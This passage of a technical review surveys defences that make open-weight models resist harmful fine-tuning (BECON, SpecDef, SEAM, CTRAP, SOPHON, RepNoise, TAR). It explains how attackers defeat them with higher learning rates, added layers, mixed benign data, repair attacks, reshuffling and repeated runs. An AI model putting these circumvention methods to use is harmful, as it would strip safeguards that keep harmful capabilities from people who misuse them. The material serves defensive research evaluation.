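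The attacker in these experiments is also weak, since it trains only a new head and uses gradient descent. In the linear case, anyone can compute the best head directly with the least-squares formula, and the computation required doesn't depend on κ in the same way. Zheng and colleagues note that an invertible θ preserves all the information needed for the permitted task. Because θ is invertible, the information needed for the harmful task is preserved too.

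### Why a slow bound does not prove slow learning

The bound on ‖w_t − w*‖² is an upper limit on how far the weights can be from the best ones, and training may do much better. In the valley, let a be 1,000 and b be 1, so that κ is 1,000. If both weights start at 1, the loss is 500.5. After one step with η = 1/1,000, x is 0, y is 0.999 and the loss is 0.5. That step removes 99.9% of the loss, although the weights are still far from w*. An attacker wants a low loss, whether or not the weights are close to any particular point.

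Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, make this objection and look for a lower bound instead, which would guarantee that some error remains. For κ above 2 and a wide range of learning rates below 2/σ_max, they derive

L(θ_{t+1}) − L* ≥ r^{3(t+1)}·(L(θ₀) − L*) − c·Σ r^{3(t−i)}·‖∇L(θᵢ)‖²

where r is 1 − 1/κ, L* is the lowest possible loss, the sum runs over the steps of the attack, and c is close to the learning rate when κ is large. The first part stays large if κ is large. The second part subtracts the squared gradients that the attacker meets along the way, so steep slopes can cancel the guarantee. A defence needs both a high κ and small gradients.

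A model can have a small gradient on harmful data without having learned the harmful task, because the remaining error can be as large as ‖∇L‖²/(2σ_min). If σ_min is tiny, the model can be in a nearly flat region of the loss and still be far from the minimum.

The lower bound is also an imperfect guide to real attacks. It assumes that the loss curves upwards everywhere and that the attacker computes each gradient on the full dataset, and neither is true of ordinary language-model training. The sum covers gradients throughout the attack, whereas the developer can directly flatten only the area near the released weights. Raising the learning rate or taking more steps also weakens the guarantee.

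### BECON's four terms

Nguyen and colleagues turned this analysis into a method for language models called BECON. It minimises

L_align + λ₁·L_plateau + λ₂·L_min − λ₃·L_max

where the three λ are weights. L_align is the ordinary error on safe answers to harmful requests, and it keeps the model refusing.

L_plateau measures how much one small step of harmful fine-tuning would help an attacker. BECON moves the weights a fixed distance ρ in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest, then measures how much that loss drops. For small ρ the drop is about ρ‖∇L‖, so reducing it flattens the harmful loss around the released weights. L_plateau gives more weight to examples whose loss changes most in that step.

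The last two terms are meant to raise κ. Calculating κ exactly for a language model would take far too much computation, so BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and finds the squared length of each group's gradient. The largest squared length gives, up to a constant, a lower bound on the largest singular value of an approximate Hessian, and the smallest gives an upper bound on its smallest nonzero singular value. BECON raises the largest squared length (L_max) and lowers the smallest (L_min).

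These substitutes are loose, and raising the longest gradient works against the plateau term. Nguyen and colleagues checked that κ rose as intended, but only for one small LoRA module in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much BECON changes κ in the models it protects.

Their tests of the κ terms and the plateau term give mixed support for combining them. They simulated a customer who sends a fine-tuning service 800 mathematics problems mixed with 200 harmful examples. They then measured the harmful score, which is the percentage of the model's answers to 699 malicious questions that a moderation model flags. For Llama-2-7B, the score was 23.9% with ordinary refusal training, 20.1% with the κ terms added, 10.4% with the plateau term added and 3.7% with both. But when news articles replaced the mathematics problems, the κ terms alone gave 13.6%, the same as both together.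 With film reviews, the κ terms alone gave 12.5%, compared with 11.2% for both.

Nguyen and colleagues also adapted Zheng and colleagues' method to the same model. On the mathematics data, the adapted method gave a harmful score of 27.8%, worse than ordinary refusal training. The method's success with linear models and image classifiers did not carry over to this model, at least in this adaptation.

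### How long BECON holds

The harder test uses an attacker who has the weights and trains only on harmful examples. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned protected versions of Llama-2-7B with LoRA and varied the number of passes through the data. They compared BECON with TAR, RepNoise, and Booster. RepNoise trains the model's internal features for harmful text to resemble noise, and Booster is an earlier method whose main term is almost the same as BECON's plateau term. The table shows harmful scores.

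| Method | 5 passes | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 50.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 53.5% | 55.8% |
| Booster | 1.4% | 2.6% | 24.3% | 48.8% | 49.2% | 51.9% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 50.5% | 52.5% |

BECON works well for ten passes, fails substantially by 20 and has lost most of its effect by 50. An attacker can also partly defeat it without extra computation by raising the learning rate. With only five passes, raising the rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 increased BECON's harmful score from 1.0% to 34.3%, and raising it to 0.0001 increased the score to 47.9%.

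Nguyen and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that BECON "continues to resist many stronger attacks" with 75 to 100 passes or high learning rates, while TAR and RepNoise deteriorate more. At 100 passes, more than half the answers are harmful with every method, and BECON is only 2.4 points better than TAR. At a learning rate of 0.0005, it is slightly worse than both TAR and RepNoise. Their claim that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it is better supported. But the comparison leaves out a model with ordinary refusal training, so it doesn't show how much of the delay comes from BECON.

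They also call BECON the most robust defence overall. It is clearly better than TAR and RepNoise against short attacks. RepNoise's apparent lead at 20 passes came from one lucky run, since its harmful scores with three random seeds were 15.7%, 44.4% and 36.9%, while BECON's stayed between 24.6% and 27.5%. Booster performs more like BECON. Its harmful score was lower in five of the six columns, though by at most 3.2 points, and BECON did better at five of the six learning rates. Booster has no terms for κ, so those terms seem to add little against an attacker who holds the weights.

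Results looked better in a separate test with full fine-tuning, where harmful scores were at most 5.9%. That test used 100 harmful examples, at most five passes and learning rates no higher than 0.00001, the range in which BECON also withstood LoRA. The protection also has some drawbacks for permitted users, including lower accuracy after fine-tuning on mathematics.

### SpecDef: the same outputs with steeper sides

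Rosati and colleagues doubt that bad local minima can stop an attacker for long, so they consider two other ways to slow gradient descent: moving the starting weights further from good solutions and increasing the curvature. They reject the first because pre-trained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks. Instead, they increase the curvature, much more directly than BECON does.

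A model with two weights shows how to slow optimization without changing a model's outputs. The model multiplies its input by u and then by v, and the correct output is the input itself, so any pair with uv = 1 is perfect. For an input of 1 and the loss ½(uv − 1)², the largest curvature at such a point is u² + v². If u and v are both 1, the curvature is 2. If u is 1,000 and v is 0.001, the outputs are the same but the curvature is about 1,000,000, which lowers the highest stable learning rate from 1 to about 0.000002.

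Their method, spectral deformation or SpecDef, does this to whole weight matrices. Any matrix W can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V preserve lengths and Σ contains the singular values, the amounts by which W stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest of these by a factor α to get a new list Σ̃, and inserts an extra layer C to cancel the change:

W̃ = UΣ̃Vᵀ and C = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ, so that CW̃ = W

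Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest singular value of the Hessian is at least a product that includes the largest singular value of a weight matrix. Increasing α therefore increases the curvature, unless the directions involved are badly aligned. Training then diverges at a normal learning rate, and if an attacker lowers the rate enough to prevent this, the updates become too small to have any effect.

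Most of the experiments changed 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. The change requires no training, and making it in ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took less than 15 seconds. Scores on four general benchmarks moved by at most one percentage point, even with an α of one billion.

### What SpecDef does to an attack

Fine-tuning an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers took between 40 and 293 steps to reach a harmfulness score of 60%, depending on the learning rate. With an α of one million, every run had diverged by the tenth step, and the average score was at most 4.3%. With an α of 10,000, every LoRA fine-tuning run on GPT-OSS-20B diverged.

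Rosati and colleagues also tried Sophia, Muon and AdaHessian, because optimizers that account for curvature seem like an obvious way around the problem. Muon performed best, but it too diverged once α reached 100,000. They explain that SpecDef also makes the curvature change sharply between nearby points, so a correction that is right at one point is wrong a short step away.

If α is too small, SpecDef can help the attacker, because steeper slopes also mean larger gradients. At the lowest learning rate in the harmful fine-tuning test, an α of 1,000 shortened the average attack from 293 steps to 33, and the final harmfulness score was 67%. Some of those runs had diverged by the researchers' definition, but the models may still have been harmful.

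The definition of divergence is generous to the defence, because a run counts as diverged once the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, has doubled. Such a model may still be useful. In one test with an α of 10,000, all three runs at the lowest learning rate counted as diverged, yet their harmfulness scores averaged 64%, above the attacker's target. The results with an α of one million are much more convincing, since the harmful answers almost disappeared.

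SpecDef also did better than IMMA in image generation, where the protected model produced no detectable nudity after LoRA training. In a test of copying Van Gogh's style, the three similarity measures were the same to two decimal places at several learning rates, which suggests that training had broken the generator completely. Rosati and colleagues count that as success because an attacker wants a working model.

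### A lock on all fine-tuning

SpecDef locks a model against adaptation to any task, not only restricted ones. It needs no harmful examples and changes the curvature for every kind of training data, so a hospital adapting the model to its own records faces the same obstacle as someone seeking help with a weapon. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef therefore provides no benign adaptability.

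SpecDef preserves whatever the model could do at release. A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge must do so first and then use SpecDef to make it hard to restore, as Rosati and colleagues did when they tested relearning on WMDP. They suggest that future work might make SpecDef selective by matching particular kinds of data to particular singular values. Zheng and colleagues' analysis indicates that this could be hard, because it requires permitted and restricted data to vary in different directions, and a language model uses much of the same vocabulary, grammar and general knowledge for both.

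### The limit theorem

Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on their own approach. The first part of the proof shows that only changes to the weight matrices can push the curvature as high as the defender likes while leaving the outputs almost unchanged. It assumes a feed-forward network, inputs of limited size, and activation functions (the simple operations between layers) that don't magnify differences and whose first two derivatives behave similarly. Rosati and colleagues argue that modern networks meet these conditions closely enough, though a very unusual architecture might not.

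The second part concerns the cost of undoing such a change. Let M be the largest singular value in any of the network's n weight matrices. An attacker can reduce this maximum to

M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1)·n layers, without altering the outputs. The network becomes roughly k times as large. If M is one million, doubling the size brings the maximum down to 1,000, tripling it brings the maximum down to 100, and a sixfold increase brings it down to 10.

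The defender gains little from raising M, because squaring it only doubles the k that an attacker needs to reach a given level, and numerical precision limits how large M can be. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on what the attacker needs, so less may suffice. Rosati and colleagues concede that SpecDef does nothing to hide its extra layers and that an attacker who recognises them can undo the defence more directly.

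They measured the extra resources needed to undo SpecDef on a model with 360 million parameters, after applying it to almost all of the model's layers. Undoing an α of 100,000 took about four times as many parameters, and undoing an α of ten million took about ten times as many by their count. In the second case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, which fits on a single consumer graphics card, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. On Llama-3.1-8B they had enough computing power to test only one protected layer, so they haven't shown the full increase in resources for a model of useful size.

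For the largest open-weight models, a fourfold increase in required memory would prevent some people from carrying out the attack. A well-funded group could still carry it out and then share the unlocked copy.

### Which defences the theorem covers

The theorem applies most clearly to SpecDef and other methods that slow training by enlarging a model's weight matrices while keeping its outputs the same. In their main text, Rosati and colleagues extend it to every open-weight defence that tries to maximise training time on unsafe objectives, but that claim is too broad and their appendix contradicts it.

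In an appendix, Rosati and colleagues examine models protected by earlier methods, including TAR and RepNoise. None had a weight matrix with a singular value much above 15, and overall the values were close to those of the original model. These defences therefore don't work by inflating curvature. The researchers think the defences more likely create directions in which the harmful loss is flat, and they conclude that their framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class".

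The theorem also doesn't cover BECON's plateau term, because that term too relies on small gradients. It partly covers BECON's κ terms, because one of them is designed to raise the largest singular value. Zheng and colleagues' method can raise κ by lowering the smallest singular value, which the theorem does not address. The theorem concerns the number of training steps, so it doesn't cover DLR-Lock, which makes each step use more computing resources.

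BECON, TAR and RepNoise had all largely failed after long attacks, and their similar scores of about 55% may just be what this fine-tuning data produces in a model with little protection left. Nguyen and colleagues cite the theorem and suggest a more complex explanation, that the scores reflect a shared limit.

A defence that falls outside the theorem can still be weak. If it relies on flat regions, an attacker can make them steeper. Rosati and colleagues found that a slight increase in curvature, far below the level at which training diverges, sped up relearning in every earlier defence they tested this way.

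## Making restricted fine-tuning damage the model

The defences described so far try to stop an attacker from teaching the model the restricted task. Another approach allows this but sets the weights so that the same training ruins the model's general ability. An attacker usually wants a model that gives harmful answers but remains fluent and knowledgeable, so one that can barely write is of little use. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) call this strategy self-destruction in *A Few Steps Further*. Henderson and colleagues had already called their models self-destructing, but their method only made the harmful task hard to learn.

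When a defence is meant to make the model collapse, researchers need to measure general ability as well as harmfulness, because a low harmfulness score may come from a model that refuses or from one that produces gibberish. They also need an unprotected model for comparison, because aggressive training can wreck any model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) chose attack settings purely to maximise harmfulness, and full fine-tuning cut an unprotected Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 59% to 18%.

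### Opposed gradients

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, present SEAM, which trains a language model until its gradients for harmful and benign tasks point in opposite directions. If g_h is the gradient of the error on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the error on ordinary ones, SEAM lowers the cosine of the angle between them:

L_sd = (g_h · g_b) / (‖g_h‖·‖g_b‖)

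The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are exactly opposed.

Suppose a model has two weights, with g_h = (3, 4) and g_b = (−4, −3). The cosine is −24/25, or −0.96. An attacker who takes one step down the harmful loss with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the weights by (−0.03, −0.04). For a small step, each loss changes by about the dot product of its gradient with that change:

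harmful loss: 3 × (−0.03) + 4 × (−0.04) = −0.25

benign loss: (−4) × (−0.03) + (−3) × (−0.04) = +0.24

The attacker gains on the harmful task and loses almost as much on everything else. If g_b were (4, 3) instead, the same step would have lowered the benign loss by 0.24. But the cosine doesn't depend on the lengths of the gradients, so opposed directions alone don't guarantee serious damage. With a benign gradient a tenth as long, the benign loss would rise by only 0.024.

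The full loss is

L = L_ul + α·L_up + β·L_sd, with α = 1 and β = 0.01

L_ul is minus the logarithm of the error on harmful answers, so lowering it raises that error. This forces an attacker to train for longer, which gives the damage more time to build up. L_up is the error on refusals that GPT-4o wrote for the same harmful requests. Without L_up, the model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing before any attack. The collapse under attack depends on L_sd. When Wang, Zhu and Wang cut β to 0.0001, an attack that normally destroyed the model left it with a harmfulness score of 67.5% and most of its general ability.

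### Estimating the gradient without the Hessian

To train on L_sd, SEAM needs to know how g_h and g_b would turn if the weights changed, which depends on the Hessian. SOPHON and TAR leave that huge matrix out of their calculations. SEAM can't, because the gradient of L_sd consists entirely of Hessian terms:

∇L_sd = H_h·δ_h/‖g_h‖ + H_b·δ_b/‖g_b‖

H_h and H_b are the Hessians of the two losses. With both gradients scaled to length 1, δ_h is the part of the benign gradient perpendicular to the harmful one, and δ_b is the part of the harmful gradient perpendicular to the benign one.

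The formula only needs each Hessian multiplied by one vector. That product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along the vector, so SEAM moves the weights a tiny distance and computes the gradient again:

H·δ ≈ [g(θ + εδ) − g(θ)] / ε

Each update therefore takes two gradients at the current weights and two at shifted ones. Wang, Zhu and Wang prove that the error in this estimate has an upper limit that shrinks roughly in proportion to ε. But if ε is too small, rounding errors are larger than the difference between the gradients. They set ε to 0.001, and found that 0.000001 and values of 0.01 or more either harmed the released model or weakened the collapse. Including L_sd roughly tripled the training time.

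### What SEAM withstood

The main tests used the chat version of Llama-2-7B. SEAM training used 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 4,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The attacker then fine-tuned the model for 250 steps on 1,000 other BeaverTails examples. The table gives harmfulness followed by general ability, which is the average score on four benchmarks, including MMLU. The results after the attack are averages over 20 runs.

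| Learning rate | Unprotected | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 5.0% / 51.6% | 5.0% / 50.8% |
| 0.00002 | 47.3% / 51.7% | 2.6% / 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% / 50.6% | 3.1% / 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% / 49.7% | 5.5% / 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% / 49.8% | 0.2% / 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% / 50.2% | 0.0% / 26.6% |

At the three lower learning rates, the model protected with SEAM stayed harmless and lost some of its ability. At the two higher rates it collapsed, and its answers became strings of words such as "to" and "the". The unprotected model kept its ability at all five rates, so SEAM caused the collapse.

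An attacker whose model collapses loses only one training run, because they still have the released weights and can try again with gentler settings. The developer therefore needs every setting to produce a model that is either harmless or useless. Wang, Zhu and Wang count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% and its general ability exceeds 30%, and they report that no attack in their main set compromised the model.

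Three other SEAM results cross that line. Llama-3.1-8B reached 12.6% harmfulness with 35.5% ability, and Llama-3.2-3B reached 17.5% with 40.4%. Llama-2 reached 11.7% with 49.7% when the attacker used categories of harm that SEAM's training had not covered. The first two harmfulness scores are low compared with those of the unprotected models, which were about 78% at the same settings.

SEAM did much worse in an independent test. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and obtained harmful answers 73.4% of the time with SEAM and 76.6% without it. They had trained SEAM on a different dataset, which may have weakened it. The attacked model was probably still fluent, because a judge would rarely count gibberish as harmful.

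### How CTRAP plants a collapse

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, define the collapse they want directly. A collapsed model gives the same meaningless word, "error", whatever the input. Their collapse loss is the average of

−ln p("error" | the text so far)

over ordinary conversations, so it is low when the model almost always predicts "error". Training on this loss alone would ruin the model for everyone. CTRAP instead applies it to the weights that the model would have after one step of harmful fine-tuning:

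L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ·L_collapse(θ − α∇L_h(θ))

L_align is the ordinary error on helpful answers and refusals, L_h is the error on harmful answers, and λ and α are both 0.1. In each round, CTRAP computes the gradient of L_h, simulates a step down it, and measures how close the resulting model is to outputting only "error". It then adjusts the original weights to bring the simulated model closer to this collapse, while L_align keeps the actual model working.

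This loss does not require the model to keep working after benign fine-tuning. Yi and colleagues rely on benign updates moving the weights in other directions. In their tests, models fine-tuned to classify film reviews, sort news articles and solve school mathematics problems did about as well on average with CTRAP as without it.

CTRAP is designed for a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload, so the attacker chooses the data but not the learning rate. The table shows the percentage of harmful exchanges after 20 passes of LoRA training. In one attack all 500 examples were harmful, and in the other a quarter of the examples were harmful and the rest were film reviews.

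| Model | All harmful, ordinary training | All harmful, CTRAP | Quarter harmful, ordinary training | Quarter harmful, CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 65.5% | 11.3% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 52.6% | 30.7% | 30.2% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 36.7% | 1.6% | 21.8% | 0.9% |

The Llama-2 result suggests that the protection weakened with more fine-tuning. Harmfulness rose from 2.7% with 300 examples to 12.8% with 400 and 30.7% with 500. Using more examples also meant more training steps.

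The evidence that the models collapsed is weaker. Yi and colleagues show answers that start normally and then repeat "error", but they don't report any benchmark of general ability after an attack. They also describe the collapse loss as rising during harmful fine-tuning, although by their formula it should fall as a model collapses. They may have plotted it with the opposite sign.

### When the weights move away

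Both methods shape how the model responds to fine-tuning near its released weights. SEAM makes the gradients oppose each other at those weights, and CTRAP accounts for one fine-tuning step beyond them. As fine-tuning moves the weights, the gradients change, and nothing ensures that they stay opposed or that the attacker's fine-tuning will still make the model collapse.

In CTRAP's own tests, protection depended heavily on α, the size of the simulated step. With 100 harmful examples, the harmful score was 2.2% when α was 0.1, but 12.2% when α was 0.01 and 10.8% when it was 0.5. Llama-2 without CTRAP scored 13.0% with the same number of examples.

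Zloczower and colleagues tested CTRAP against a longer attack, with 9,000 harmful examples and 3,375 steps of LoRA training. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how useful the answers were for the harmful request, and measured general ability with questions from the same four tests as SEAM. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B protected with CTRAP rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. The unprotected Zephyr had started at 0.664, so applying CTRAP had lowered general ability more than the attack did. On Llama-3.1-8B at the same learning rate, models protected with CTRAP and five other defences all ended within 0.013 of the unprotected model's harmfulness. Each result comes from a single run, but in all 72 runs on protected models, harmfulness was higher at the end than at release.

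*SDD* (2025), one of the other five defences, also aims to make the model self-destruct. It trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that retraining those answers should also damage its ability to follow instructions. Hossain and colleagues tested it by searching for attack settings that raised harmfulness but lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. The average harmfulness of the SDD versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B was within 0.04 of that of the unprotected versions. An attacker can evidently avoid most of the damage by searching for suitable settings.

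SEAM may be less local. Wang, Zhu and Wang tried very low learning rates with up to 50,000 steps, and in the longest runs the model collapsed, with harmfulness at zero. A 12,500-step run ended with 9.9% harmfulness and 39.2% ability, just under their threshold for a compromised model. They did not track the angle between the gradients during an attack, so it is unclear whether the gradients stayed opposed or early damage was enough. Zloczower and colleagues did not test SEAM.

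In their developers' tests, every fine-tuning attack on SEAM and CTRAP trained the model on examples of harmful answers. An attacker could instead use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers it generates itself. *Token Buncher* (2025) proposes a separate defence against that. Neither trap protects against someone who elicits the harmful knowledge without training.

### Mixing in benign data

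An attacker can also train on harmful and benign data together. In the two-weight example, the gradients sum to (−1, 1), so a step on the combined loss with the same learning rate changes the weights by (0.01, −0.01). This step lowers both losses by 0.01, which is 25 times less progress on the harmful task than before but does no damage to the benign one. Some small step will lower both losses unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

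In one of two tests of mixed data, Wang, Zhu and Wang fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca with up to a fifth of the examples replaced by harmful ones. At one fifth, harmfulness was 9.5% with SEAM and 76.6% without it, so the protection held. But the SEAM model's general ability was 50.8%, almost the same as before the attack. The benign data had prevented the collapse, leaving the model's resistance to learning harmful answers as the remaining protection. They did not test a larger share of harmful data.

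Second, they added the benign loss to a purely harmful attack, with a weight of up to 0.2. Harmfulness rose from 3.1% to 9.4% and general ability from 42.7% to 44.6%, so both moved slightly in the attacker's favour. In the two-weight example, a weight of 0.2 is far too small to stop the benign loss from rising, and the attacker would need a weight close to 1. (SEAM's harmfulness scores are almost identical across the two tests, at 5.5%, 5.5%, 9.1% and then 9.5% or 9.4%, so one set may contain a copying error.)

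CTRAP's tests with film reviews also mix the data, but they don't show whether the reviews preserved the model's general ability.

Repairing a collapsed model seems much harder. Wang, Zhu and Wang trained a collapsed Llama-2 for 50 passes over 10,000 benign examples, harmful examples or a mix of both, and its general ability never rose above 25.8%. However, an attacker who can go back to the released weights doesn't need to repair the collapsed model.

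### Honest users near the restricted domain

An honest user might trigger the collapse if their data pushes the weights in a similar direction to harmful data. For example, a company building a content filter may need a model that can write realistic examples of abuse.

Wang, Zhu and Wang fine-tuned the protected Llama-2 on 2,000 prompts that sound sensitive but are harmless, paired with helpful answers. The model's general ability rose from 50.8% to 52.4%, and the share of safe prompts it wrongly refused fell from 16% to 8%. However, they used LoRA, which barely triggers the collapse even with openly harmful data, where the model's ability stayed between 43.6% and 48.6%. The test therefore can't show that full fine-tuning on borderline data is safe. CTRAP's benign tasks were all far from the restricted domain, so they also leave the question open.

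## How the restrictions fare against adaptive attackers

Most of the attacks described so far were chosen by the people who designed the defences. An adaptive attacker can use any method that works, and which methods work depends largely on what the attacker has access to.

In NTLBench, Hong and colleagues compared attackers with different kinds of data. They attacked five defences in 15 ways, using CIFAR and STL, photograph collections that share ten classes. An unprotected classifier trained on one collection scores 65.7% on the other, while guessing gives about 10%. Each attacker had a tenth of the training set and made up to 50 passes through it. The table gives the highest restricted accuracy, in per cent, that any attack of each kind reached.

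| What the attacker used | Number of attacks | NTL | CUTI-domain | CUPI-domain | H-NTL | SOPHON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (as released) | – | 9.9 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 9.9 | 24.8 |
| Permitted data, ordinary fine-tuning | 4 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 11.4 | 16.2 | 38.1 |
| Permitted data, repair attack | 1 | 44.3 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 63.7 | 60.1 |
| Restricted images without labels | 6 | 52.8 | 63.8 | 43.6 | 42.1 | 56.7 |
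| Labelled restricted images | 4 | 37.8 | 15.9 | 58.4 | 53.3 | 72.9 |

All these figures come from one pair of datasets and one network. Hong and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across repeated runs, so a difference of a few points between two defences is little evidence that one is better.

### Attackers with only permitted data

Ordinary fine-tuning on permitted data barely affected NTL, CUTI-domain and CUPI-domain. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that their NTL models withstood fine-tuning on 30% of the permitted data.

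The repair attack uses the same data but gets very different results. Hong, Shen and Liu developed it after finding that NTL and CUTI-domain models do badly even on slightly altered versions of permitted images. Repairing that weakness also raises accuracy on restricted images to between 44.3% and 63.7%, which restores between 62% and 96% of the accuracy that the defence had taken away. Accuracy on permitted images falls by at most 3.8 points, and for SOPHON it rose by 14.3 points.

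This attacker never sees a restricted image. Anyone who uses the model for its permitted purpose probably has enough data to try the attack, so a developer can't rely on restricted data being hard to get. Hong, Shen and Liu also proposed training the model from the start to treat altered permitted images like the originals, but NTLBench doesn't include this fix among the five defences.

Harmless data can undo restrictions on language models too. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested the protected models released by the developers of RepNoise and TAR. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its willingness to answer harmful questions. This took about 3 to 4 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, less than half as many as the largest harmful fine-tuning attack they repeated from RepNoise's own tests.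 The TAR model regained most of its accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions after they fine-tuned it on text on which its training was meant to preserve performance.

The developers described both methods as removing or unlearning harmful information. Qi and colleagues argue that training on unrelated data could not bring back information that had been removed, so the models must have kept it in some form. The repair attack suggests the same about the image classifiers.

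### Restricted images without labels

Hong and colleagues tried six methods of unsupervised adaptation, which needs no labels, and for every defence at least one method raised restricted accuracy above 40%.

No single attack worked against all five restrictions. The attack that raised accuracy to 63.8% on CUTI-domain reached only 20.1% on H-NTL. The one that worked best on H-NTL reduced NTL and CUTI-domain to about 9% accuracy on both permitted and restricted images. A developer who tested CUTI-domain with that attack alone would have concluded that the restriction held. An attacker without labels can't directly measure which attempt succeeded, but labelling a few dozen images by hand would probably be enough to tell.

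### Labelled data and the worst-case rule

Judged only by fine-tuning on labelled restricted images, CUTI-domain looks like the strongest of the five defences. None of the four attacks got it above 15.9%. But an attacker with labelled images can ignore the labels and use the unlabelled method that reached 63.8%, almost the level of an unprotected model. The labels therefore can't leave this attacker worse off. If V(H) is the highest restricted accuracy that any attack can reach with the data H, then

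V(H) ≥ V(H′) whenever H includes everything in H′

When a test shows the better-equipped attacker doing worse, it has not found that attacker's best method.

The attack on CUTI-domain that reached 15.9% seems to have failed because the fine-tuning ruined the whole network, as accuracy on permitted images fell from 85.1% to 13.3%. Gentler training might have worked much better. In the digit tests by Ding and colleagues, lowering the learning rate made full fine-tuning of a CUTI-domain model far more successful.

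A defence is only as strong as its worst result, which an average can hide. CUTI-domain's restricted accuracy averages 21% over all 15 attacks and stays below 16% under 11 of them, but an attacker who tries them all gets 63.8%. The highest restricted accuracy that any of the attacks reaches is 52.8% for NTL, 60.6% for CUPI-domain, 63.7% for H-NTL, 63.8% for CUTI-domain and 72.9% for SOPHON. The true worst cases may be higher, since an attacker could try methods beyond these 15.

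### Two tests of SOPHON

SOPHON has the worst result in NTLBench, although it is the only one of the five methods that simulates fine-tuning during its training. SOPHON withstood labelled fine-tuning in the main test by Deng and colleagues, which differs from the NTLBench test in several ways.

| | Deng and colleagues | NTLBench |
|---|---|---|
| Classes in the two domains | Different | The same |
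| Network | CAFormer | VGG-13 |
| Attacker's share of restricted training data | Half | A tenth |
| Passes through that data | 20 | Up to 50 |
| Permitted accuracy, unprotected and protected | 99.6% and 96.2% | 88.2% and 69.5% |
| Restricted accuracy before the attack | 10.0% | 24.8% |
| Restricted accuracy after the attack | 15.2% | 72.9% |

The shared classes are probably the main reason for the gap. A model that must still recognise aeroplanes and cats in one collection needs most of the same knowledge to recognise them in the other. Deng and colleagues protected a classifier for ten quite different classes, so their model could lose more of what the restricted task required without failing at its permitted one. STL itself isn't unusually hard to restrict, since accuracy on it stayed below 20% after fine-tuning when Deng and colleagues used it as the restricted domain for their own classifier.

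Hong and colleagues may also have tested a weaker version of SOPHON. They limited every defence to 50 passes of training, although they remark that SOPHON needs an extremely high number. Their SOPHON model had lost almost 19 points of accuracy on permitted data and still scored 24.8% on restricted images. Ordinary fine-tuning on permitted data then raised its accuracy on that data by up to 13.9 points, which suggests that its original training had stopped too early.

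The choice of network seems to matter less. Of the five architectures Deng and colleagues tried, the defense did worst on a VGG network, where accuracy after the attack was still only 18.0%. A longer attack doesn't explain the difference either, because 50 passes over a tenth of the data amount to five passes over all of it, and 20 passes over half amount to ten.

NTLBench is therefore poor evidence about how well SOPHON can block a task that has little in common with the permitted one. But Deng and colleagues' own longer runs with Adam and Adadelta show that the 15.2% figure doesn't hold against an attacker who varies the settings.

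### Rerunning the attacks on RepNoise and TAR

RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Tamirisa and colleagues called TAR "the first method robust under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider". Qi and colleagues found that both claims depended on details of the tests that an attacker could easily change.

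The smallest change was to the order of the training examples. RepNoise's original test code never shuffled them, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues kept the same model, code, data and settings, but turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. RepNoise's published results fell within the range of these runs. But at two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs produced a model about as harmful as an unprotected one after the same attack.

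They also repeated three of TAR's published attacks in this way. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of them failed completely and that the third brought biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. In the best of five runs, all three attacks exceeded 60%, close to the unprotected model's score of about 70%.

TAR made some of these attacks unreliable, but an attacker can try again. If an attack works one time in five, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

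Attacks were more reliable when run with a widely used public library instead of the developers' own code. The RepNoise model became as vulnerable as the unprotected one, and attacks on TAR succeeded more consistently. For RepNoise, one likely reason is that the original code also trained the model to reproduce the padding that makes all examples the same length, which wasted part of the attack. About three quarters of the questions in RepNoise's test set also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model, so its original scores are hard to interpret.

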